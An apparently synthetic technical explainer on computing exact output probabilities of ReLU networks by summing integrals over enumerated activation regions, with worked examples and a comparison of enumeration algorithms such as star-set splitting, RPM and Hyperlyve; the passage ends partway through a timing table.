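# Exact output probabilities of ReLU networks by enumerating linear activation regions

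## What does it mean to ask for the probability of a network's output?

A ReLU network is a neural network that alternates affine maps (multiply by a matrix, add a vector) with the function max(0, x). If its input is random, so is its output. The output probability is the chance that the output lands in a chosen set. It is usually estimated from trial runs, but integrating over the inputs gives the exact value. Researchers in neural network verification, who prove statements about trained networks, call the wider task probabilistic or quantitative verification.

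A ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many flat-sided pieces, and on each piece it is a single affine function. The exact approach lists the pieces, computes the probability on each one, and adds up the results. The main obstacle is that the list may be very long.

### The network, the input and the target set

The input x is a list of d numbers. The first layer computes W₁x + b₁, where W₁ is a matrix of weights and b₁ is a vector of biases. Each entry of the result is one neuron's preactivation. The neuron then applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so a neuron is active when its preactivation is positive. The next layer does the same to the new vector with its own weights and biases, and a final affine map gives the output f(x). The weights and biases are fixed after training, so f is deterministic and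 all randomness in the output comes from the input.

Call the random input X. Its density φ is a non-negative function whose total integral is 1, and the probability that X falls in some region is the integral of φ over that region. (For an input that takes separate values, such as a person's sex, a sum replaces the integral.) The target set Y is the set of outputs whose probability someone wants to know. The problem is then to compute

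P(f(X) ∈ Y) = ∫ φ(x) dx, over all x with f(x) ∈ Y.

In *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks*, Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues (2025) start from this integral with the target "output at most y". Varying y gives the cumulative distribution function, which determines the whole distribution of the output.

The probability can be computed by hand for a network with one input and two neurons. Let f(x) = max(0, 2x − 1) + max(0, 1 − 4x), with x between 0 and 1, and let the target set be all outputs of at least 1/2. The output reaches 1/2 when x ≤ 1/8, through the second neuron, and when x ≥ 3/4, through the first. If X is uniform, the probability is 1/8 + 1/4 = 3/8. If the density is instead φ(x) = 2x, which gives more weight to larger inputs, the probability is 1/64 + 28/64, or about 0.45. The integration is trivial here. The harder step is finding the inputs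 that lead to the target, which form two separate intervals even in this tiny network.

In higher dimensions the pieces are polytopes. A linear inequality, such as 3x₁ − x₂ ≤ 5, describes a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. A polytope is a bounded set defined by finitely many such inequalities, for example an interval, a polygon or a box. The target set is usually described by linear inequalities too. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) write the target set as Cy ≥ a, with one row of the matrix C for each inequality. This form can also express which option a network ranks first. For example, "the first of five scores is the smallest" amounts to four inequalities, y₁ ≤ y₂ through y₁ ≤ y₅.

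When the target is a single inequality, Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, fold it into the network's last affine map, so that the network has one output and the target becomes f(X) > 0. They also pose the problem as deciding whether the probability is at least some threshold η. A method that computes the probability itself answers this question for every η.

### Why a yes or no can be too little

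Ordinary verification checks whether f(x) satisfies a property for every x in a bounded set, often a small box around one input. The result is either a proof or a counterexample. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls this qualitative verification and contrasts it with measuring how often the property holds under a given input distribution.

A proof that no input violates the property, where one is available, is the stronger result because it makes the violation probability zero under every density on that set. A counterexample is much less informative because it doesn't show whether the bad inputs are few or many. For example, *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) lists exact violation rates for three of the ACAS Xu networks, which are 45 small networks for collision avoidance in crewless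 aircraft. On one safety property, with inputs uniform over the property's box, the rates are 0.15%, 1.43% and 2.20%. A yes/no verifier returns "unsafe" for all three, although the highest rate is almost fifteen times the lowest.

Failures can be far rarer than that. Using the verification tool *StarV*, Tran, Choi and colleagues computed a violation probability of about 9.07 in a million for another ACAS Xu network under Gaussian (bell-curve) input noise. Calling this network "unsafe" is correct but doesn't help anyone decide whether the risk is tolerable, which depends on how often the network runs. At one such input per second, a violation would occur on average once every 31 hours, and at one per day, once in about 300 years.

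For some properties there is no yes/no version to fall back on. Take a network that approves or rejects loan applications. A common fairness criterion, demographic parity, compares the approval rates of two groups:

P(yes | disadvantaged group) / P(yes | advantaged group) ≥ γ,

where, as Boetius and colleagues note, γ = 0.8 is a common choice. If the network approves 30% of one group and 40% of the other, the ratio is 0.75 and the network fails. No single applicant violates this criterion, so a search for a counterexample has nothing to find. The two conditional probabilities do reduce to the plain kind, however. Each is the probability of "in the group and approved" divided by the probability of "in the group", so four ordinary probabilities settle the matter.

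The probability is the wrong thing to compute when an attacker picks the inputs, because the attacker needs only one bad input, however rarely it would occur by chance.

### Where the density comes from

In engineering, the randomness in the input usually comes from sensor noise. The network receives the true state of the aircraft plus a measurement error, and the density describes that error. Li and colleagues use Gaussian noise because they consider it the most popular model in practice. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so it is awkward for ordinary verification, which uses bounded input sets.

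For decisions about people, the density is a population model, a probabilistic description of who applies. *Fairness as a Program Property* (2016) envisions a government agency publishing such a model, which could be built from census data. Organisations would have to check their decision procedures against it. Boetius and colleagues did something similar on a small scale by fitting a Bayesian network, a model that breaks a joint distribution into conditional ones, to US census data. They used it as the input distribution for networks that predict income.

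The density can also come from the earlier steps of a generative program, which draws random values and computes with them. For example, the program might draw an age, then a level of education given the age, then an income given both, and pass all three to the network. These steps determine the density, so no one has to write it down as a formula.

The density is an assumption, whatever its source, and any error in it carries over to the computed probability. *Quantifying Program Bias* (2017) used its verifier, FairSquare, to check 39 fairness problems under several population models. FairSquare found the program fair in every problem it could settle when the model treated all attributes as independent, but it found many of the same programs unfair under models that captured correlations between attributes. Several of the unfair programs were decision trees that didn't use a person's sex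 but did use other attributes that carried information about it.

The probability of a rare failure is especially sensitive to mistakes in the assumed input distribution, which an exact integral cannot correct. Suppose a network fails whenever a Gaussian error exceeds 4.3 standard deviations in one direction, which has a probability of about 8.5 in a million. If the true standard deviation is 10% larger than the engineers assumed, the same failure point lies only 3.9 standard deviations out, and the probability is about 46 in a million, more than five times as high.

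One response is to stop relying on a single density. *Make Sure You're Unsure* (2021) requires the property to hold for a whole class of distributions, on the view that the precise noise distribution is usually unknown. This is a different, more cautious question than what the probability is under one distribution.

### What sampling costs

The obvious way to estimate P(f(X) ∈ Y) is Monte Carlo sampling, which means drawing N random inputs, running the network on each, counting the number K of outputs that fall in the target set Y, and reporting K/N. This works for any network, ReLU or not, and requires no knowledge of its internals. *SAVER* (2024), a Python toolbox for probabilistic verification, uses sampling and allows unbounded inputs. The number of samples needed for a given accuracy does not depend on the input dimension or the number of neurons, though a larger network takes longer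 to run on each one.

The error does depend on the probability itself. If the true value is p, the estimate from N samples has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N). Dividing by p gives the relative standard error, which for small p is close to 1/√(Np). Since Np is the expected number of hits, a relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 hits. At p = 9 in a million, that means about 11 million samples. A relative standard error of 1% requires about 10,000 hits, or 1.1 billion samples.

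Testers often see no failures in N samples, which happens with probability (1 − p)^N if the failure rate is p. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So N samples without a failure support only the claim that p is below about 3/N, at 95% confidence. At that confidence, a million samples without a failure show that the rate is below about 3 in a million, and showing that it is below one in a billion takes about 3 billion.

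Sampling works better for common events. With 10,000 simulated applicants from each group, the approval ratio of 0.75 in the loan example has a standard error of about 0.015, which is small enough to distinguish it from 0.8. A network can evaluate 20,000 inputs very quickly. Sampling is therefore enough for approval rates unless the ratio is very close to the threshold.

High confidence also requires fewer extra samples than it might seem. With no failures in N samples, moving from 95% confidence to a one-in-ten-billion chance of error multiplies N by less than eight, because N depends on the error chance only through its logarithm. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018) uses this in its sampling-based tool, VeriFair. The paper acknowledges that FairSquare gives the stronger guarantee in theory, because FairSquare never responds incorrectly and VeriFair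 may, but it sets VeriFair's chance of error so low that it has essentially no effect on the results. This is a fair reply to anyone who objects to confidence levels on principle. However, the number of samples needed to observe a rare event still grows in proportion to 1/p, where p is the event's probability. Importance sampling, which draws more inputs from the regions where failures seem likely and then corrects for the bias, can greatly reduce that number if there is some information about where failures occur.

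### What an exact value adds

An exact method has no sampling error, so its result needs no confidence level. Two people who run it on the same network with the same density get the same number. A probability of 9 in a million is no harder to compute than one of 30% just because it is smaller. The amount of computation depends mainly on how many pieces the network divides the input space into.

Exact calculation and sampling can be used to check each other. Tran and colleagues report an exact probability of 9.07 in a million alongside a Monte Carlo estimate of 0.4 in a million from 10 million samples. If the exact value were right for the distribution sampled, the run should have produced about 90 violations, give or take 10, but the estimate corresponds to only 4. Chance cannot explain a shortfall of nine standard deviations, so either the two calculations used different input distributions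 or one of them contains an error. An exact method gives the intended probability only if its code is correct and it uses the intended density, and drawing a few million samples is a simple way to check.

A guaranteed interval is a pair of numbers that certainly enclose the probability, so it is stronger than an estimate but weaker than an exact value. Li and colleagues compute intervals because they consider exact calculation intractable. For the network with the 9-in-a-million failure rate, and a Gaussian input of their own, they place the probability of safe behaviour between 0.9847 and 1.0000. This took 47 seconds with parallel computing, while the exact figure took Tran and colleagues 21 minutes on different hardware. The interval is about 1,700 times as wide as the failure probability that Tran and colleagues found, and it is consistent with a network that fails once in a hundred times,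 nine times in a million, or never.

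## How does the probability become a sum over polytopes?

An input's activation pattern is the list of neurons that are active on it. The network is a single affine map on the inputs that share a pattern, so the probability is a sum of ordinary integrals, one per pattern.

### From a pattern to an affine map

Let h₁ = W₁x + b₁ be the first layer's preactivations, and let hₗ = Wₗ ReLU(hₗ₋₁) + bₗ be those of each later layer l. The last layer's h is the output f(x). For each hidden layer, let zₗ be a vector with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one, and let diag(zₗ) be the diagonal matrix with zₗ on its diagonal. For any input with this activation pattern, multiplying hₗ by diag(zₗ) has the same effect as applying the ReLU, keeping the active values and setting the others to zero.

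Chaudhari and Moura (2025), in *ReLU Networks as Random Functions*, use these matrices to collapse the network one layer at a time. They start with C₁ = W₁ and d₁ = b₁ and then compute

Cₗ = Wₗ diag(zₗ₋₁) Cₗ₋₁

dₗ = Wₗ diag(zₗ₋₁) dₗ₋₁ + bₗ.

Every input with this pattern has preactivations hₗ = Cₗx + dₗ. The output is f(x) = Cx + d, where C and d are the last layer's Cₗ and dₗ.

### From a pattern to a polytope

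The recursion works for any pattern of zeros and ones, including patterns that no input produces. An input produces a given pattern when every hidden neuron's preactivation has the right sign. Entry i of Cₗx + dₗ must be positive if the pattern marks that neuron as active, and zero or negative if it doesn't. (Chaudhari and Moura print a minus sign before d in this condition, but their recursion requires a plus.) This gives one linear inequality per hidden neuron. Within a bounded input box, the inputs that satisfy all of these inequalities form a convex polytope, called the pattern's activation region.

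An input satisfies all the inequalities exactly when the list is its own activation pattern. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) prove this by induction over the layers in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*. The first layer's preactivations don't depend on the pattern, so the first inequalities test their true signs. The second layer's inequalities use a formula that holds only if the first layer's pattern is correct, but any input that satisfies the first inequalities has exactly the first-layer outputs that the formula assumes. For that input, the second layer's inequalities therefore also test the true signs, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer. If no input produces the list, the inequalities contradict each other and the region is empty.

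### The sum

Every input lies in exactly one activation region, so the probability is

P(f(X) ∈ Y) = Σ ∫ φ(x) dx,

where the sum runs over all patterns and each integral covers the inputs in that pattern's region with Cx + d ∈ Y. If the target set Y consists of the outputs with Ay ≥ a, substituting y = Cx + d gives ACx ≥ a − Ad, which is again linear in x. The part of a region that maps into the target is therefore a smaller polytope, with one extra cut for each inequality in the target. When the density itself has a different formula on different pieces of the input space, Kofnov and colleagues intersect with those pieces too and sum over both lists.

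The whole calculation takes place in the input space, which is convenient because different regions can map to overlapping sets of outputs. Krapf, Hagn and colleagues (2024), in *Piecewise Linear Transformation*, work in the output space instead. To find the output density at a point y, they add the contributions from every region that can produce y, correcting each for how much its affine map stretches or shrinks volume.

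A network with N hidden neurons has 2^N candidate patterns, though many may be empty. Chaudhari and Moura tested the sum on a network that separates two classes of points in the plane. It has 12 hidden neurons, few enough to go through all 4,096 candidates. The calculation gave a false-positive rate of 14.49% and a false-negative rate of 8.76%, compared with 13.10% and 9.78% from a million simulated trials. The calculation used Gaussian mixtures fitted to the data, whereas the simulation used the data themselves, so the gap probably comes from the fitted density rather than the sum.

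### A two-input example

Let X be uniform on the unit square and let

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The first layer has weight rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) and biases −1 and 0. The output layer has weights (1, −1) and no bias. If both neurons are active, the recursion gives C = (1, 1) − (1, −1) = (0, 2) and d = −1, so f(x) = 2x₂ − 1. The same calculation gives f for the other three activation patterns.

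The two neurons switch on and off along the diagonals of the square, which cut it into four triangles of area 1/4.

| Triangle | First neuron | Second neuron | f(x) | Area where f > 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | active | inactive | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 1/16 |
| Right | active | active | 2x₂ − 1 | 1/32 |
| Bottom | inactive | active | x₂ − x₁ | 0 |
| Left | inactive | inactive | 0 | 0 |

To find the probability that f exceeds 1/2, cut each triangle with that condition. In the top triangle it becomes x₁ + x₂ > 3/2. The line x₁ + x₂ = 3/2 cuts a corner of area 1/8 off the square, and half of that corner lies in the top triangle. In the right triangle the condition is x₂ > 3/4, which leaves a right-angled triangle with two sides of length 1/4. In the other two triangles f never rises above 0. Since the density is 1 everywhere, areas are probabilities, and

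P(f > 1/2) = 1/16 + 1/32 = 3/32.

The same cuts with a general threshold t between 0 and 1 give P(f > t) = 3(1 − t)²/8.

### Why shared boundaries don't matter, with one exception

The regions are disjoint if active neurons are given a strict inequality and inactive neurons a weak one. Linear programming solvers accept only weak inequalities, however, so in practice neighbouring polytopes share a face. Kofnov and colleagues call such polytopes "almost disjoint". A face has no volume, so the integral of any density over it is zero. If the input has no density, a shared face can have positive probability. For example, if two sensors round their readings to the nearest tenth, the readings will sometimes be equal, so the diagonal x₁ = x₂ has positive probability.

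The exception is a neuron whose preactivation is zero throughout a region. Suppose the example network also had a second-layer neuron ReLU(f). On the left triangle, f is exactly 0, which satisfies both "at least 0" and "at most 0". A program that uses weak inequalities for both states would list this triangle under two patterns and count its mass twice, so the region masses would add up to 5/4.

*Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that such cases are rare. For a fixed pattern, a neuron's preactivation is a non-constant polynomial in the inputs, weights and biases taken together, and the zeros of such a polynomial have zero volume. So for almost every choice of weights and biases, no neuron has a zero preactivation on a region of positive volume. But a particular network can still be an exception. For example, in a network without biases, if a whole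 layer is inactive, every preactivation in the next layer is exactly zero. Checking that the region masses add up to 1 catches the double counting.

### Target sets that are not convex

Suppose a network scores five classes and the highest score wins. The outputs where class 3 wins form a convex set. The outputs where it loses form a union of four overlapping half-spaces, one for each class that could score higher than class 3. Adding the probabilities of these half-spaces would count an output twice whenever two classes beat class 3.

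In this case it is easiest to compute the probability that class 3 wins and subtract it from 1. A more general method is to put the conditions in order, say A₁ to A₄, and cut the target into these pieces:

- A₁ holds.
- A₁ fails and A₂ holds.
- A₁ and A₂ fail and A₃ holds.
- A₁, A₂ and A₃ fail and A₄ holds.

The pieces are convex and don't overlap, and together they make up the target. *A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction* (Kurscheidt, Morettin et al., 2025) shows that the ordered list has only N pieces for N conditions, whereas spelling out whether each condition holds would produce 2^N − 1. For the five classes, that means 4 pieces instead of 15, and so at most 4 integrals per activation region.

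Any combination of linear inequalities with "and", "or" and "not" splits into disjoint convex pieces. *Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration* (Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani, 2024) builds a general verification method on this fact. One of its examples has two numbers x and y between 0 and 1 and a yes/no variable A, with the rule that x + y ≤ 1 whenever A is true. The rule allows three convex pieces, one with A true and two with A false. With the paper's weights, the integrals over these pieces are 1/6, 1/24 and 1/3, which add up to 13/24. The probability that A is true, given the rule, is 1/6 divided by 13/24, or 4/13. A ReLU is an if-then rule about a linear inequality, so the same splitting produces the activation regions.

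### Single outputs with positive probability

In the two-input example, f is 0 on the whole left triangle, so the single value 0 has probability 1/4 and is called a point mass. f is positive on the top triangle and the upper half of the right one, so P(f > 0) = 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8. P(f ≥ 0) also includes the left triangle, so it equals 3/8 + 1/4 = 5/8.

The specifications "the output must be positive" and "the output must not be negative" therefore differ in probability by 25 percentage points for this network. The choice between them is easy to overlook because both forms are in use. Wang and Tsiotras write their target with a strict inequality, while Li and colleagues use a weak one. Small changes to the threshold also matter. The probability that f exceeds 0.01 is about 0.37, and the probability that it exceeds −0.01 is about 0.63.

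A point mass appears whenever C is zero on a region with positive mass, for example because every neuron in some hidden layer is inactive there. When a network has several outputs, C can also flatten a region onto a line or a plane. Krapf and colleagues note that this happens regularly, so an ordinary density cannot in general describe the output. They use a separate density on each flattened piece. In classification, two scores can tie with positive probability, so the specification must define which class wins a tie.

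Chaudhari and Moura also found jumps in the output's cumulative distribution function when they added Gaussian noise to the inputs of their 12-neuron network. The jumps probably come from a region where the network is constant, which gives a single output value positive probability. For Gaussian inputs the output is a mixture of truncated Gaussians, and Chaudhari and Moura attribute the jumps to truncation to separate intervals. Their explanation seems wrong because a gap between intervals would make the cumulative distribution function flat.

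### What a second layer changes

A second-layer neuron, ReLU(f − 1/2), added to the example switches on at the boundary f = 1/2. In the top triangle, this boundary is a straight segment from (1/2, 1) to (3/4, 3/4). In the right triangle, a second straight segment continues to (1, 3/4). The boundary bends where it crosses the diagonal x₁ = x₂ because the first layer's second neuron switches on there and changes the formula for f.

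The new boundary cuts the top and right triangles in two and misses the others, so the network has six activation regions. Three neurons have 2³ = 8 conceivable patterns, but the two with the new neuron active and the first neuron inactive are impossible, because f is at most 0 when the first neuron is inactive. The new neuron is active with probability 3/32, which equals P(f > 1/2) above because a target with one inequality acts like one more neuron.

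*Deep ReLU Programming* (2020) has a similar example on the whole plane, in which two first-layer neurons and one second-layer neuron produce seven regions. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) calls the boundaries of later neurons "bent hyperplanes". They bend only where they cross the boundaries of earlier neurons, so they are flat within any one region of the earlier layers. This is why activation regions stay convex at any depth.

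Linear regions, the maximal connected sets on which the network is a single affine function, need not be convex. If the enlarged network outputs ReLU(f − 1/2), its output is zero on four of the six activation regions. These four join into one linear region, so there are three linear regions. The zero region is not convex, because the output is 0 at (1/2, 1) and (1, 3/4) but 1/8 at their midpoint, (3/4, 7/8).

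The literature often confuses the two notions. Stargalla and colleagues found six different definitions of a linear region in earlier papers. For one small network with two inputs, the count ranges from three to seven depending on the definition. Two of the seven activation regions in that example have no area. The choice of definition affects published region counts but not the probability, because regions without volume contribute nothing and the integral over two merged regions is the sum of their integrals. Activation regions are the practical choice for integration because they are convex.

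### Other activation functions

Leaky ReLU multiplies negative preactivations by a small slope γ, such as 0.01, instead of replacing them with zero. The derivation stays the same except that the diagonal matrices contain γ in place of 0, but the output probability can change noticeably. With leaky ReLUs in the two-input example, f on the left triangle becomes γ(2x₂ − 1), which is positive on the upper half and negative on the lower half. The point mass disappears, and P(f > 0) and P(f ≥ 0) are both 1/2, however small γ is.

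Other piecewise-linear activations also work, but the pattern must record which piece applies, not just its slope. Chaudhari and Moura warn that a list of slopes alone can describe several separate polytopes. For example, a function that limits its input to the range from 0 to 1 has slope 0 both below 0 and above 1. Its upper piece also has a constant value of 1, which the recursion must add to the offset.

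Max-pooling, which outputs the largest of k numbers, is also piecewise linear. The pattern records which number is largest, and this adds k − 1 linear inequalities. Convolution and average pooling are affine, so they add none.

Smooth activations such as tanh have no linear pieces, so the sum is no longer exact. Krapf and colleagues suggest replacing them with piecewise-linear approximations. Kofnov and colleagues obtain a guarantee by building one ReLU network that never exceeds the original and another that never falls below it. If g₁(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ g₂(x) for every input, then

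P(g₂(X) ≤ y) ≤ P(f(X) ≤ y) ≤ P(g₁(X) ≤ y),

and the sum over polytopes applies to both outer terms. More linear pieces bring the two bounds closer together but also increase the number of regions.

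## How are the regions found?

An ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden neurons, which gives 2^300 possible activation patterns, or about 2 × 10^90. Almost all of them are empty, meaning that no input produces them. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) reports 39,835 activation regions in one of these networks over a bounded set of inputs. Testing every pattern is infeasible, so enumeration algorithms start from a nonempty region and reach the others by splitting it or by crossing its boundaries.

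Most of these algorithms solve linear programs. A linear program (LP) is the problem of maximising or minimising a linear function subject to linear inequalities. LP solvers also detect when the inequalities contradict each other, which is how the algorithms identify empty regions. The amount of computation a method needs depends mostly on how many LPs it solves per region.

### Splitting with star sets

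A star set, or star, consists of a centre c, some basis vectors, and linear inequalities on the coefficients of those vectors. If the basis vectors are the columns of a matrix V, the star contains every point

x = c + Vα, where Pα ≤ q.

For example, the unit square is a star with centre (0, 0), the identity matrix as V, and coefficients between 0 and 1.

Passing such a set through a ReLU network requires only two operations, and both take little computation. An affine map turns x into Wx + b = (Wc + b) + (WV)α, which changes the centre and the basis but not the inequalities. Cutting the star with a half-space g·x ≤ h adds the inequality (g·V)α ≤ h − g·c without changing the centre or the basis.

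*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a survey, notes that the affine map is harder to apply to a polytope stored as inequalities in x. Rewriting Ax ≤ a in terms of y = Wx requires the inverse of W, which doesn't exist when a layer changes the number of coordinates. The program must then eliminate variables one by one, which can produce a huge number of new inequalities.

*Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023) sets out the exact algorithm for pushing a star through the network. In each layer it applies the affine map and then handles the neurons one at a time. Two LPs give the smallest and largest preactivation of neuron j over the star, and there are three cases:

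- If the smallest value is at least 0, the neuron is active everywhere and the star stays as it is.
- If the largest value is at most 0, the neuron is inactive everywhere, so coordinate j becomes zero.
- Otherwise the star splits. One copy gains the inequality "preactivation at least 0". The other gains "at most 0", and its coordinate j becomes zero.

After the last layer, each star corresponds to one activation region. If the coefficients are the inputs themselves, as in the unit square, then the star's inequalities describe the region's polytope, and its centre and basis are the d and C of the affine map f(x) = Cx + d. This is everything the sum over polytopes needs. (A ProbStar, the kind of star that Tran and colleagues use, also has a probability distribution on the coefficients.)

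In the two-input example from the previous section, the first-layer preactivations, x₁ + x₂ − 1 and x₁ − x₂, both range from −1 to 1 on the unit square. The first neuron splits the square in two, and the second splits each half, which leaves four triangles. The second-layer neuron's preactivation, f − 1/2, ranges from −1/2 to 1/2 on the top triangle and from −3/2 to 1/2 on the right one, so the neuron splits both. It is never positive on the other two triangles, so they stay whole. This gives the same six regions as before and takes seven range checks, or 14 LPs.

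Every intermediate star contains at least one final region, so with N hidden neurons and R regions, the algorithm solves at most 2NR linear programs. For the ACAS Xu network above, that is at most 24 million. The algorithm is output-sensitive, meaning its running time is roughly proportional to the number of regions that exist, not to the 2^N conceivable patterns.

Memory use depends on the order in which the program processes the stars. If it finishes each layer before starting the next, it must hold every star in memory at once. It can instead follow one star through all the layers, integrate the density over the resulting region, delete that star, and return to the most recent split. At most one star per neuron is then waiting to be processed at any time. Each star can be processed independently, so the work can also be divided among processors.

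### Skipping stable neurons

Many LPs are unnecessary because simple arithmetic can often show that a neuron doesn't split the star. The program stores a lower and an upper limit for each coefficient. It bounds the preactivation from above by adding up the largest contribution each coefficient could make on its own, and from below by adding up the smallest. If the two bounds have the same sign, the neuron needs no LP.

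On the bottom triangle of the example, x₁ lies between 0 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 1/2. The preactivation x₂ − x₁ − 1/2 is therefore at most 1/2 − 0 − 1/2 = 0, so the neuron is inactive. On the left triangle the preactivation is constant. Neither triangle needs LPs, so the second-layer neuron requires four instead of eight. The bounds can be too wide because they let x₁ and x₂ vary independently, which ignores the triangle's slanted sides. On the top triangle, they give −1 to 1/2, but the true range is −1/2 to 1/2. When the bounds have opposite signs, they don't show whether the neuron changes state within the triangle, so the program solves the LPs.

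*Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) applies this idea to stars whose centre and basis vectors are images. Its algorithm first rules out the pixels that cannot split the star, then computes exact ranges only for the rest. This matters more for image networks than for ACAS Xu because a single layer can have thousands of neurons.

A neuron that is stable over the whole input set needs to be checked only once, since every later star is a subset of that set. Smaller input sets tend to have more stable neurons, so enumerating the regions in a small box around one input can be easy even when enumerating them over the network's full input range is infeasible.

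### Walking between neighbours

Vincent and Schwager (2022), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, don't split anything. Their algorithm goes from one finished region to the next:

1. Run the network on any input, record the activation pattern, and compute the region's inequalities, one per hidden neuron.
2. Find the region's facets, which are the flat faces that actually bound it.
3. Work out the activation pattern on the other side of each facet, and put it in a queue unless it has turned up before.
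4. Take the next pattern from the queue and repeat until the queue is empty.

This finds every region, because it is possible to get from any region to any other by crossing facets.

Step 2 takes the most work. Most of the inequalities are redundant, meaning the others already imply them. To test one, the program removes it and maximises its left-hand side subject to the rest. If the maximum satisfies the removed inequality, that inequality is redundant. In the worst case this takes one LP per hidden neuron for every region, or 300 LPs per region for ACAS Xu. Vincent and Schwager reduce the number of LPs by first computing the smallest box around the region. Inequalities that hold on the entire box are redundant, and this quick check can find up to 90% of the redundant ones.

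Crossing a facet usually switches one neuron, but it can switch more. Suppose the two-input example has a second-layer neuron ReLU(f). On the left triangle f is 0, so this neuron is inactive. In the top triangle f is positive, so crossing from left to top switches on both this neuron and the first-layer neuron whose boundary forms the facet. A program that switched only the first-layer neuron would get an activation pattern whose region has no area, and might stop there. RPM's crossing rule avoids this by rechecking every neuron whose preactivation is zero along the facet.

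Each region has few facets to cross. Gaines and Bi (2026) prove in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* that, for almost all weights, regions have on average at most 2d facets, where d is the input dimension, however wide or deep the network is. In their 5-input networks with four hidden layers of 16 neurons, which had about 5 million regions each, the average was 9.80, just under the limit of 10. Nearly all the work therefore goes into finding the few inequalities that define a region's facets.

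RPM must store the patterns it has found, but a pattern for 300 neurons takes only 38 bytes. The full list of inequalities for one ACAS Xu region takes about 14 kilobytes, and the program can delete it after integrating over the region. Vincent and Schwager say that layer-by-layer methods, by contrast, must keep all intermediate polytopes and produce nothing usable if interrupted. This is true of programs that process every star in one layer before moving to the next, but not of programs that take one star through all the layers before starting another.

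RPM can stop as soon as it finds an unsafe region. On two ACAS Xu networks that violate a safety property, it took 0.01 seconds, while a layer-by-layer method took 5 to 7 seconds. On two networks that satisfy the property, RPM had to complete the search and took 20 and 32 seconds, compared with 9 and 17 for the layer-by-layer method. Computing a probability requires the complete search, so the second comparison is the relevant one, and there RPM took about twice as long.

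In any walk, a rounding error can make the solver wrongly classify a facet as redundant, and the program may then never reach the region behind it. Gaines and Bi reduce this risk by slightly relaxing the inequality under test. In a probability calculation, the region masses can also be added up afterwards, and a total below 1 means that at least one region is missing.

### Enumerating cells layer by layer

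The first layer's boundaries are flat, so they form a hyperplane arrangement, and algorithms for listing the cells of an arrangement are older than the interest in ReLU networks. The next layer's boundaries are also flat within each cell, so the same algorithm can run again inside each one, and so on through the layers. Drammis, Berwick and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Algorithms for Exact Enumeration of Deep Neural Network Activation Regions*, turn this into a general framework and discuss three algorithms that could list the cells.

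Exhaustive search tests all 2^n sign patterns of a layer with n neurons, using one LP for each. This is reasonable if the first layer has no more neurons than the network has inputs, because then most patterns usually exist.

Incremental enumeration adds one boundary at a time and splits the cells that it crosses. This is much like splitting stars, except that the program keeps one known point inside each cell. When it adds a boundary, this point shows that one side of the cell is non-empty, so the program needs only a single LP to check the other side.

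Reverse search (Avis and Fukuda, 1996) walks through the cells without keeping a list of those it has visited. A fixed rule assigns each cell except the starting one a single parent among its neighbours, such as the first cell that a straight line towards the starting cell enters. The cells then form a tree, and the program steps into a neighbour only if the current cell is that neighbour's parent. It reaches each cell exactly once, and its memory use doesn't grow with the number of cells. The best known worst-case bounds for reverse search and incremental enumeration are of the same order, but Drammis and colleagues report that incremental enumeration is usually much faster in practice.

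In *Fast and Exact Enumeration of Deep Networks Partitions Regions*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) describe their method as an adaptation of reverse search, but the algorithm they print splits cells incrementally. For one random layer with 8 inputs and 128 neurons, it found 386,566 regions out of 2^128 conceivable activation patterns. Random sampling with the same computing time found 35% of those regions. The regions that sampling misses are mostly small, so missing them has little effect on a Monte Carlo estimate of a probability unless the target set lies in them.

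Drammis and colleagues used exhaustive search for the first layer and incremental enumeration for the second, with 99 parallel workers. Their networks classified handwritten characters from images of 196 to 784 pixels and had two hidden layers of 11, 13 or 15 neurons each. The largest count was over 100 million regions. A network with 30 hidden neurons has only about 1.07 billion possible activation patterns, so roughly a tenth or more of them corresponded to regions. When the fraction is that high, an output-sensitive algorithm saves little over checking every pattern. Adding two neurons to each layer multiplied both the number of regions and the running time by about ten.

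Each first-layer pattern was a separate task in this experiment. In one network with 15 neurons per layer, a task took 43 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 30 seconds. At that rate, the 32,768 tasks would take one worker about 16 days and 99 workers about four hours. Task times varied widely because first-layer cells with many active neurons contained more second-layer regions. Giving each worker a fixed share would have left some idle, so the workers took new tasks from a common queue.

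### Combining the two approaches

Hyperlyve, the program of Yarbrough and colleagues, moves between neighbouring regions within one cell of the previous layer at a time. Each cell is a separate job with its own short list of visited patterns, so the processors don't need to share a list. The program's purpose is to prove that control systems are stable, which also requires finding every region.

After crossing a boundary, Hyperlyve solves one small LP to find the largest ball that fits inside the new region. If the radius is practically zero, it discards the region. Otherwise it passes the inequalities to Qhull, a standard geometry program, which finds all the facets and vertices at once instead of using a separate LP for each neuron. The computation Qhull needs rises steeply with the input dimension, however, and Yarbrough and colleagues expect LPs to become the better choice as the dimension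 grows.

Hyperlyve was compared with RPM and with Gaines and Bi's program Relucent on a 64-core machine, with a one-hour limit per run. All times are in seconds.

| Network | Hidden layers × neurons | Inputs | Regions | Hyperlyve | RPM | Relucent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-Index | 5 × 128 | 1 | 236 | 4.6 | 2.7 | 105.2 |
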